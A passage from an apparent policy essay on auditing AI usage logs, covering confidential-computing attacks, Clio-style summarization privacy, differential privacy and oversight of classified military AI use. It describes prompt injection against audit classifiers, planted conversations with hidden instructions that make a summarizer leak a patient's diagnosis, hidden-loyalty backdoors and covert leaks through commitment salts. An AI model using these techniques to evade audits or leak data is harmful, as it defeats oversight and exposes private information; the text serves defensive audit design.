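Choosing the model is harder. Both sides need its weights if they want to inspect it, and the simplest way to provide them is to use a model that anyone can download. But then Voss can download it and try different wordings until one makes it answer "harmless". This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text as instructions to follow when it should only read it.

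A model that only the audit firm holds is harder to practice fooling, but Larkmoor would have to trust the firm not to misuse it. Suppose the firm trained it to flag a harmless entry whenever Larkmoor's researchers mention a certain training method. Larkmoor could later show that the flag was wrong, but the firm would already have learned that the researchers had mentioned the method. A reasonable compromise is to use five models from different makers and raise a flag only if three agree. Voss would then have to fool three models to avoid a flag, and a spy would have to corrupt three to get information out through one.

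The program will also flag honest work. One remedy is to let the person responsible appeal by submitting evidence, which the program evaluates inside the sealed hardware using prompts that both sides have signed. A public list of failed appeals would expose anyone who kept resubmitting slightly different excuses. Appeals suit a customer who wants to clear its name, but inviting Voss to appeal would reveal that she was under suspicion. Larkmoor instead gives the program the company's records before the sweep starts, including its register of approved test models and the hashes of its training files. The program can then check whether the 400 examples Voss saved reached the next model.

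An open-source prototype of this kind of system runs in real sealed hardware and uses an open model to read the entries, though so far it has run only example plans. In one of these, a separate step checks an AI company's monitoring prompts against a published policy, and the prompts then run on a customer's chat messages.

### OpenMined's pilots

Outsiders have studied real company logs without seeing the individual records. OpenMined, which develops open-source privacy software, arranged this after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Governments and technology companies wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms lead people to extremist content, but the data was private and the algorithms were trade secrets.

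The UK government's case study *OpenMined* describes how OpenMined installed its software, PySyft, at the video site DailyMotion and at LinkedIn. Researchers wrote their code using invented data with the same structure as the real data. Each platform's server then ran the code on its log of how users interacted with the recommendation system, and returned the results with random noise added to protect individuals. Four outside researchers took part in the pilot, which ended in November 2023. The first researcher produced basic statistics about both platforms, which the others could build on.

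OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* describes a second pilot, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The institute evaluated a model using a biology dataset, without revealing the dataset to Anthropic or seeing the model's weights. OpenMined concludes that AI companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access.

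The pilots support that conclusion for research that a company is willing to host. But in OpenMined's workflow the company approves each question, and in the first pilot the platforms also decided how much the answers could reveal in total. A company that wanted to protect Voss could reject a question about Exemption 12. So before anyone falls under suspicion, Larkmoor's contract has to specify who approves the plan. PySyft was also not yet ready for use on private data without OpenMined's help, according to the case study.

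### Breaking the hardware

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of sealed hardware, says the design assumes that whoever hosts the machine will not physically attack the chip or its connections. Most cloud customers can accept that. But if the machine is in Larkmoor's own building, the auditor has to trust the company under audit not to attack it.

Researchers showed in 2025 that such an attack can be carried out with equipment costing less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the attack, called TEE.fail, in which the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system. The attack extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make any program look like the agreed one, and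 can also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI processors.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and an earlier attack to a shared weakness. When these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address, the result is always identical, so an observer can recognize repeats. Changing this requires new hardware.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a device that silently discards memory updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The attack works on both Intel and AMD machines, and on Intel machines it can forge attestations. The attacker needs control of the server as well as the device (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

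Other attacks use only software and need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a dishonest operator of an AMD machine can read and change protected memory and forge attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another attack on AMD processors that recovers data from protected machines.

Intel (2025) replied to TEE.fail that its products are still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. According to SecurityWeek, both companies had said the same about two earlier attacks. This position is defensible toward customers who rent machines in a guarded data center, but an audit on Larkmoor's premises would need protection that neither company promises.

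A forged attestation would be the worst failure. If an attacker broke one chip and forged its attestation, the key holders would send their partial decryptions to an ordinary computer. Whoever controlled that computer could read the whole quarter's log, even though the key is divided among five holders.

Larkmoor can reduce the risk by putting the machine in a data center that neither it nor the audit firm controls. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded sites resist physical attacks better. The key holders can also record the chip's identity when it is new and accept attestations only from that chip, which makes keys stolen from other chips useless. They can also send their partial decryptions for one day's entries at a time, so that if someone discovers a break during the sweep, the remaining days stay sealed.

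Recording the chip's identity also helps against attacks that divert a user's connection from a genuine machine to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can do this without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the attack. The protocol checks which software a machine runs, but not where the machine is.

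### Services that keep no readable log

Some services run the AI model itself in sealed hardware, so that the operator can't read what users write. One example is Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which SC Media lists among the systems affected by the diversion attack. The operator of such a service may have no readable log to give an auditor. The auditor could still check several things:

- Attestations show which model and system prompt the service used, and whether its software keeps copies of prompts.
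- As under a zero data retention contract, billing records usually show how much each account used the service, and commitments can confirm a text that a user later produces.
- A second program in the same hardware can read each prompt and release only a verdict from a fixed list.

The last option needs safeguards, because the operator could turn a search for weapon recipes into a search for political opinions by changing one sentence in the software's instructions. The attestation should therefore cover those instructions, and the operator should publish them or let outsiders approve them.

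Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system for detecting misuse by customers who want zero data retention, or by people using their accounts. The system stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from late 2026. Anthropic argues that thieves who use a customer's stolen passwords are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behavior. The system suits that problem because the customer wants the thief caught, but it helps an outside auditor less if the suspect runs the customer's organization.

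### Summarizing many conversations

Anthropic wanted to learn how people use its Claude models without having its staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system it built, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
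2. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group, along with some from neighboring groups for contrast. It then writes a title and a short description.
5. A model checks each description and removes those that contain private information.
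6. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to "writing a dark comedy".

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private data. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, Larkmoor could summarize its 2 million entries for about $1,000, though entries as long as Voss's would cost more.

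The results are suitable for public reports because they can show how common a type of request is without revealing who made it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used the system on 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests violating Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%, or about five conversations if the figure applies to the whole sample.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic uses Clio to find out who broke its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can link the results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorized staff can see these results. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and banned them.

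### Opening the tool to outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, run their own studies. Anthropic (2026) reports that each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May but received only groups of conversations and their sizes. Anthropic reviewed the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that could help people misuse its models, but otherwise had no say in what the researchers published.

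Because nobody could read the conversations, the researchers had trouble telling when a badly worded question had produced misleading groups. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected faulty wording.

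The appendix also warns that a model told to name a problem in every conversation will find one in every conversation. The model tends to exaggerate minor faults too, so it might label a correct answer "overconfidence" because it was given without hedging. This is a serious danger for an audit, because the prompt "Which rule did this entry break?" will produce false reports about people who broke none. The list of possible answers therefore has to include "no rule".

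Anthropic also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the results. They had two weeks, the published groups and $1,000 in Claude credit. They identified no users, but the wording of one description let them link a group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to require substantially more users per group in future studies.

### Extracting one patient's diagnosis

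The Imperial researchers worked only from published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) considered an attacker who also plants conversations for the system to read. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it a mix of real chats from WildChat and invented medical ones.

Suppose an attacker knows a man's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to know what disease he has. The attacker starts many conversations that mention the same details, so that Clio groups them with the man's conversation. The attacker's conversations also contain hidden instructions that tell the summarizing model to include the medical history from the group. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49. The man's conversation brings the group to 50, and Clio publishes a description that may reveal his disease.

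The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and was right nearly every time it gave an answer. The 65% figure comes from a version of Clio built on Qwen, a family of open models. With Claude models, which Clio's prompts were written for, the attack gave an answer for 17% of the targets and was right every time. Well-informed guesses made without seeing Clio's output were right for 22% of all targets, but this attacker, unlike a guesser, knows which answers are right.

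Those tests used 1,000 chats from WildChat. With larger samples, the planted chats ended up in the same group as the target less often. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate with Claude models fell from 26% at 1,000 chats to 2% at 100,000.

Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 descriptions that had given away a disease, and the model that runs Clio's privacy check didn't reject any of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, often because they contained no names.

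After Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic questioned how feasible it was but acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its appendix, Anthropic describes planting conversations as possible but far too much effort for the reward. The attacker doesn't know a study's question or dates in advance. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, form a large enough group, and get past both software and human reviewers.

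Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, and people who know them, may have learned a study's design beforehand. They argue that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant large numbers of conversations, which malicious groups reportedly already do. Annamalai and colleagues also built a version meant to get past reviewers by hiding the disease in a harmless-looking request for a paper about COVID-19.

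For Claude's public traffic, Anthropic's answer seems mostly right. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a stated goal that every group should represent at least 1,000 users. To meet that threshold, an attacker would need far more planted accounts than the tests assumed. But the attack shows that Clio's layers of protection offer no guarantee.

Anthropic's reasons don't apply to Larkmoor, which reads its whole log instead of a random sample, on dates set by a contract. Someone with privileged use could easily plant 49 entries about a colleague's illness. A minimum of 1,000 users per group wouldn't help, because the log covers only 400 people, so every group would be excluded. Larkmoor therefore doesn't publish written summaries of its log. Voss could also disguise her requests by planting text that tells the model to describe them as routine testing.

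In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested a simpler failure, in which summaries quote the conversations directly. Mehta planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and distinctive phrases in 3,000 invented conversations. Summaries that quoted examples leaked at least one planted item in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleting strings that looked like identifiers stopped every leak, but it also removed 41% of the groups. The result somewhat overstates how well the defense works, because the filter included patterns for the planted items. The filter would also miss a phrase like "an elderly man with a kidney infection", which contains no email address or phone number but might identify a patient in a small town.

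### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces these filters with a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a published result. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let x and x′ be two logs that are identical except that one has an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

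The number e is about 2.718. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so any result is almost as likely without the record as with it. The δ allows for a small chance of exceeding the limit, often about one in 100,000.

The simplest way to achieve this is to add random noise to a count. Suppose Larkmoor wants to publish how many people used Exemption 12 in a quarter, and the true number is 7, including Voss. It adds a random integer k, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). With ε = 1, Larkmoor has a 6.3% chance of publishing 9. If Voss hadn't used the exemption, the true number would be 6 and that chance would be 2.3%. The ratio between the two chances is exactly e, so someone who sees the 9 learns very little about her.

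Each published answer weakens this protection, because the ε values add up. Four answers with ε = 1 can together reveal as much as one with ε = 4. In OpenMined's first pilot, the platforms set a limit on this total, called a *privacy budget*, and the software enforced it.

The definition protects one record at a time, and someone like Voss has many. If she made eleven requests, a system with ε = 1 per request would only guarantee ε = 11 for all eleven, and e^11 is about 60,000. Larkmoor can protect people instead of requests by counting at most 20 sessions from each person and making the noise 20 times as wide. Published totals would typically be off by about 28, which hardly matters for a total in the thousands but would make a total of 30 meaningless. The cap also hides heavy use, because the capped count for 400 people can't exceed 8,000 even if they have 20,000 sessions under exemptions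 in a quarter.

### What Urania gives up

Adding noise to a written summary is harder than adding it to a number. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the summaries. Its system groups conversations with a method that adds noise to the center of each group, then adds noise to the group sizes and drops groups that appear too small. For a sample of conversations in each group, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the top keywords to the model that writes the summary, so a hidden instruction in a conversation never reaches that model.

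Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chats and compared it with a simplified version of Clio. With no noise, Urania's summaries covered 91% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. Coverage fell to 72% with a total ε of 17 and to 8% with a total ε of 5, and at 5 the number of groups also fell from about 3,700 to 300. Models used as judges picked Urania's summaries over the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time, but they scored both below 1.4 out of 5 on average, so this is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are better.

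To see what these settings protect, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. Leaving δ aside, the output can raise that suspicion to at most the following levels:

| Total ε | e^ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 17 | 24 million | 99.9996% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve less. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on Urania with ε = 25, a setting that guarantees almost nothing in theory. With Claude models, the share of the attack's answers that were correct fell from 100% to 48%, partly because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary. With ε = 50 and Qwen models, all of the answers were correct again. So even weak noise helped more than Clio's privacy check, but a setting strong enough to give a meaningful guarantee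 made Urania miss most topics.

### Looking for one person

An auditor looking for Voss needs an alarm that depends strongly on her entry, which differential privacy prevents. If E in the definition is the event that the program raises an alarm, then the chance of an alarm with her entry in the log is at most e^ε times the chance without it, plus δ. If the program raises a false alarm in one of every thousand quarters and ε is 1, the chance with her entry is at most about 0.27%.

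The program would need an ε of at least 6.8 to have a 90% chance of catching her at the same false-alarm rate. At that setting, the output could also raise an outsider's suspicion about anyone else's entry from 1% to 90%. Adding noise or improving the program can't remove this conflict, because both figures follow from the same formula.

Clio has a similar limit, though not one set by a formula, because it discards small groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. An auditor can still use group summaries to decide where to look. For example, if requests about hidden loyalties tripled after the board created a new exemption, the auditor might ask why.

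To find Voss, Larkmoor needs a program that checks entries one by one and flags the suspicious ones. Such a program protects people by limiting who sees its output, rather than by grouping their entries with other people's. Its main weakness is false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless entries, the quarter's 2 million entries will produce about 2,000 false flags. Even if it caught nine out of ten real violations, more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. A board committee that spent an hour on each flag would need a full working year to review one quarter's flags.

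Running the program only on the 20,000 sessions under exemptions would cut the false flags to about 20. Larkmoor would then miss someone who abused a model without claiming an exemption, so it could also check a random sample of the other entries.

Counting flags per person also helps. Each of the 400 people averages 50 such sessions a quarter. If false flags were random, three or more would fall on the same person about once in thirty years. But they aren't random, because someone who studies hidden loyalties for work will trigger the program every week. Voss may be such a person, so her eleven flags are a good reason to look at her work but not evidence that she did anything wrong.

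The audit firm's 500 test entries also can't show that false flags are rare. Even if all 500 were harmless and the program flagged none, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 12,000 false flags across the whole log. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless test entries. A more practical measure is the share of opened entries that turned out to be harmless, which the auditor can update after each release order.

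### What a flag should contain

The key holders need enough information to judge whether opening an entry is justified, but not so much that the flag itself gives the entry away. Larkmoor's flag for the 9 March request looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entries | 1,506,318, and the approval it points to, 1,506,102 |
| Rule | "Nobody may use an exemption to put a hidden loyalty into a model that Larkmoor will release" |
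| Verdict | "Possible violation", from four of the five models |
| Saved files | No exact match in the next model's training data |
| Related entries | Flags on ten other nights under the same pseudonym |
| Track record | Of the last 12 entries opened for this rule, 9 were harmless |
| Program | Hash of the signed plan, with the chip's attestation |

The track record is there because people tend to trust a computer's output too much. A key holder who sees that nine of the last twelve flags were wrong will ask what other evidence there is of a violation. A result of "no exact match" doesn't clear Voss, who could have edited the file.

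The flag leaves out any explanation in the model's own words. An explanation would help the committee decide, but it could quote the customer's diagnosis or repeat Voss's research to people who have no right to read either. It would also let Voss influence the committee, because hidden instructions in her prompt might make the model write that she was obviously innocent. The auditor can read the explanation later, under the same release order as the entry.

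## Auditing classified government use

Larkmoor wrote the rules for its own log and picked the people who hold the keys, but it can't do either for a military customer. Suppose its model runs on a defense department's classified network, and a deputy secretary named Martin Hale asks the model to summarize everything the department holds on eleven journalists. He gives the purpose as "insider threat review". Hale may be running a lawful leak investigation or looking for ways to intimidate the press. The log entry for his request is on computers that Larkmoor doesn't own, and almost nobody who might want to check it has clearance to read it.

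### What an AI company can see

On 1 May 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these networks hold information up to the secret level and others hold more sensitive material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reports that Anthropic's Claude was the only AI the department allowed in classified settings before the new deals.

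OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes part of the company's agreement with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The agreement sets three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls, including classifiers that separate suspicious requests from acceptable ones. Some OpenAI engineers and safety researchers have clearances and work with the department. The company says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the limits.

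The contract language on that page doesn't cover logs, including who records the department's requests, how long anyone keeps them, or whether OpenAI's staff may read the ones its classifiers let through. A classifier can check a request without keeping a copy, so OpenAI's claim could be true at the time and an auditor could still have nothing to examine a year later. Cleared employees who saw something alarming could not describe it to colleagues without clearances, probably including most of the company's board. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would struggle to explain publicly why.

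Most of the terms are also hard to check from the text of a single request:

| Term | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons | Whose data the request covered, and evidence of what the user meant to do |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | The number of requests about each person over weeks or months |
| No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human | Which system received the output, and who approved the next step |
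| No use by the department's intelligence agencies without a new agreement | The agency behind each account |

An auditor could check the last term with a list of accounts. For the others, the auditor needs a log that covers many requests and records what happened afterwards. Hale's request might pass a classifier because he stated a respectable purpose, and he could later say he was looking for a leaker and never meant to monitor the journalists.

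### Contracts that outsiders can't read

Outsiders can't be sure which terms apply. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They cover deals that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Many pages are heavily redacted, and only OpenAI's contract reflects a deployment on classified networks.

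One version of OpenAI's contract calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both call this version a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the clause and the department removed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. In a separate document dated 6 February, both sides agreed to a version with the same number.

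OpenAI may well be right, since an agency can easily release the wrong file. If both sides had published a cryptographic commitment to the contract on the day they signed it, either could now prove which text was final. This would have cost almost nothing and required no new technology.

Congress doesn't seem to know much more. Senator Warren's office complains that the department has released no meaningful information about its contractual guardrails and has not told Congress how it uses the tools. Warren is a critic of the administration, but the redactions support her first claim.

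### Why the military resists its suppliers

Forethought thinks companies are badly placed to police government use, partly because of zero data retention. A company also has a commercial reason not to scrutinize such a large customer too closely. The contracts even call for the companies to forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that the reasoning behind this was dubious and its implications dangerous.

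A supplier that insists on limits can lose government work, as Anthropic did. It wanted its Department of Defense contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department refused, arguing that it must be able to use defense software for "all lawful purposes". The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In May, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the new classified agreements excluded the company. By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic was challenging both designations in court. A court in California had ruled on one, and the federal appeals court in Washington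 had yet to decide the other.

The department has reasonable grounds for resisting. If a supplier can switch off a use that the law permits, an unelected company decides what the military may do. Michael also told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, because any model can fall behind its rivals. Secrecy is another reason to keep companies at a distance. A company that reads the requests learns about targets and plans, and with eight suppliers, a foreign spy has eight sets of employees to recruit from.

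But these reasons for not letting the supplier be the auditor don't apply to an auditor from another part of the government. By insisting on "all lawful purposes", the department accepts that unlawful uses are prohibited, and somebody has to be able to check whether they occur.

### What public oversight could look like

Forethought proposes changes to US law. The comprehensive logs it wants agencies to keep would count as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious AI behavior to a court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security. Whistleblowers in that field would get better protection, especially for talking to Congress.

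The first of these would change the most. Agencies may destroy federal records only on a schedule approved by the National Archives, so deleting Hale's entry would normally break the law. The department would have to keep its own copy even if its contract barred Larkmoor from keeping one. The public would still not see the log, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts classified material.

Automatic reports would help when everyone around Hale is loyal to him or afraid of him. But as Forethought's proposal is worded, the reports concern the AI's behavior. A model that summarized the files on eleven journalists when asked might have done nothing suspicious, so the software would also have to check what people ask for.

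More staff would do little for GAO without better access to records. It can sue most agencies that withhold them, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Congress would have to change that rule too. Forethought thinks such changes are achievable because Congress can attach them to the defense and intelligence bills it passes every year. The need is also growing, since a recent executive order gives parts of the government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

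### Auditing the FBI's searches

The nearest working precedent is the audit of FBI searches under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The databases also hold messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search them for an American's name or email address. A search is proper only if the person running it is looking for foreign intelligence, has specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and words it narrowly enough to avoid unrelated material.

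The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) recounts the FBI's history of improper searches. Auditors noticed a rise around 2016. In 2018 the court that supervises the program found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In 2020 and 2021 auditors still found improper searches for people arrested in connection with protests, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

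Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division read the search logs. They can't access the FBI's systems themselves, so the FBI sends them the logs every week. A 2024 law required the department to audit, within 180 days, every search the FBI had labeled as concerning an American. The lawyers check each search against the written reason for it, question the person who ran it if something is unclear, and report violations to the court and Congress.

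| Year to November | Searches for Americans' data | Share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | No figure |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No figure |

The failure rates cover slightly different periods from the counts, and the last rate covers April 2024 to April 2025. The 2025 count comes from Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Most of the jump in 2021 came from a single investigation of foreign hackers, so the later fall looks steeper than it was.

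In the year after the 2024 law, the lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches, counting repeats, and found that 127 broke at least one rule. Of the 68 that failed the legal standard, 37 had typing errors, 13 were too broad, and 18 lacked enough supporting facts. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a similar overall compliance rate of 98.9%.

In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that searches left out Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. Searches of that data then fell sharply, and the court could see no other explanation for the drop. The FBI also made users write their own reason for a search instead of picking one from a menu, and later made them do so before running the search. A lawyer must now approve every search about an American. Searches about politicians or journalists need the deputy director's approval, and political appointees may not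 take part.

An AI log could copy most of this. Hale would have to write down the facts behind his request before the model answered, and someone outside his office would have to approve a request about journalists.

The FBI audits also show that a log can mislead its readers by leaving out searches. In August 2024 the lawyers learned that the main search system had a filter for finding particular people's messages. They concluded that each use of the filter was a separate search, but the system had never recorded those uses, so nobody could check them. An AI system's log could have a similar gap if it covered chat requests but not, for example, an agent's database searches.

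Another weak point is that the full audit covers only the searches that FBI staff themselves label as concerning Americans. Reviews of 10,667 searches with the opposite label found 64 that did concern Americans. Most mislabeling looks accidental, but one employee did it to see the results without writing a reason. The FBI also keeps no record of the few sensitive requests that the deputy director turned down, so nobody can see what people tried to do. Hale's log should include the requests that an approver refused.

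Several officials also feared that auditing was leading staff to skip searches they ought to run. Searches about Americans fell by more than 90% in the year to November 2024, and some employees spoke of "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, so the evidence for this fear is secondhand. The good compliance figures also deserve some caution, since the DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the lawyers' judgments and did not review individual searches.

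This audit system may not last. The head of the FBI's internal audit office, which also read every search about an American, left in April 2025, and the office had more than a dozen vacancies. The legal duty to audit every search was due to end by 20 April 2026. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 because Congress did not renew it. A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers were in no hurry to act. Collection can continue for now because a court authorizes it a year at a time, and each authorization stays valid even if the law behind it expires (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026).

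### Keeping the entries inside

About 175 searches a week is few enough for lawyers to read them all. Suppose Hale's department adds 6,000 entries to its AI log on an ordinary day. Software will have to read most of them, and the department will want every word to stay on its classified network. The scheme could work like this:

1. A logging server on the network encrypts each entry and adds a commitment to a Merkle tree, as Larkmoor's does.
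2. GAO runs a second storage site on the same network and receives a copy of every encrypted entry, so the department can't destroy the only one.
3. A one-way device, which can send data but not receive any, passes the signed root of the tree and the number of entries to the outside.
4. A special court, the intelligence committees and GAO each store what the device sends.

A security officer will worry about the third step, because a spy who controls the server could hide a message in the root. The spy would try different salts until the root began with the bits they wanted. With the graphics card from the earlier guessing example, they could set roughly 40 bits, or five bytes, in an hour. That is enough to leak a date or a rough location, and they could leak five more bytes an hour later.

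The department can mostly close this gap by removing the choice of salts. Each year, the department and the court jointly set a secret seed, and the server derives every salt from it by a fixed rule. A cleared inspector can repeat the calculation to check whether the server followed the rule. A spy could still experiment with the wording of a request, but would have to leave the chosen request in the log.

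### What the count gives away

If the server sent out a commitment for each entry as soon as it arrived, anyone who received the commitments could count them. At an average of 250 an hour, chance alone moves the count up or down by about 16. If 20 planners each make four extra requests in an hour, the count rises by 80, which is five times the normal variation. Real traffic is less regular, so an observer would compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

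A foreign intelligence service with a source in any office that receives commitments could learn a great deal this way. For example, if the count had jumped about 60 hours before each of the last three operations, the next jump would suggest that another operation was about 60 hours away.

Hourly roots like Larkmoor's would hide the minute of each request but not how many requests were made, because each root comes with a count of entries. Leaving out the count would only partly help, since the length of an inclusion proof reveals the tree's approximate size. Auditors who open two entries can also tell from their positions how many entries came between them.

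### Batches of a fixed size

The server can hide the number of real entries by adding the same number of entries to the tree in every batch, filling unused places with blank ones, and sending every root at a set time. Outsiders then see the total rise by the same amount however much the department uses the AI. If more real entries arrive than a batch can hold, the rest wait for the next one. The server must never send an extra batch or skip one, since outsiders could read either as a change in usage.

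Suppose an operation raises the department's traffic from 6,000 entries a day to 30,000 for three days, with no more than 6,000 in any hour. Each place in a batch holds 64 KB of encrypted text, and longer entries take up several places. For simplicity, the table assumes that every entry fits into one:

| Schedule | Places per batch | Blanks on an ordinary day | Longest ordinary wait | Time to clear the backlog after the operation | Storage per copy per year |
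|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 8,192 | 27% | 24 hours | 30 days | 0.2 TB |
| Daily | 16,384 | 63% | 24 hours | 4 days | 0.4 TB |
| Daily | 32,768 | 82% | 24 hours | No backlog | 0.8 TB |
| Hourly | 8,192 | 97% | 1 hour | No backlog | 4.7 TB |

The small batch in the first row has room for only 2,192 entries beyond the ordinary 6,000, so the 65,424 left over from the operation take a month to work through. During that month, the entries auditors would most want to check have no commitment outside the department, and whoever controls the server can rewrite them.

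The last row is the best choice because the extra storage that padding needs is a smaller problem than delay. Even though 97% of the entries are blank, a year's worth fits on one large hard drive. The department can shorten the remaining one-hour delay by sending each new commitment straight to a machine that its inspector general runs on the classified network, where no outsider can count the commitments.

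Hale might try to disguise a real request as a blank. The fixed rule for salts prevents this if it also determines the text and encryption key of every blank. An inspector's program can then recompute all the blanks in an hourly batch within seconds, and a disguised request would not match its recomputed blank.

The audit can give away secrets in the same way. If the software sent a report to the court only when it found something, the department would see the message leave and could start hiding evidence. Each hourly message should therefore carry five encrypted reports, most of them blank. The court should also publish one sealed release order every Monday, real or blank. If it has three real orders in a week, two have to wait, so it needs an exception for emergencies, and the public learns from each use of the exception that something urgent has happened.

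### Dividing the key among branches

The simplest way to divide the key is to give each branch of government one share and let any two branches open an entry. But if the president's party controls Congress, the executive and the congressional leadership could use their shares to read their opponents' entries without asking a judge. They could also refuse every request the court approved.

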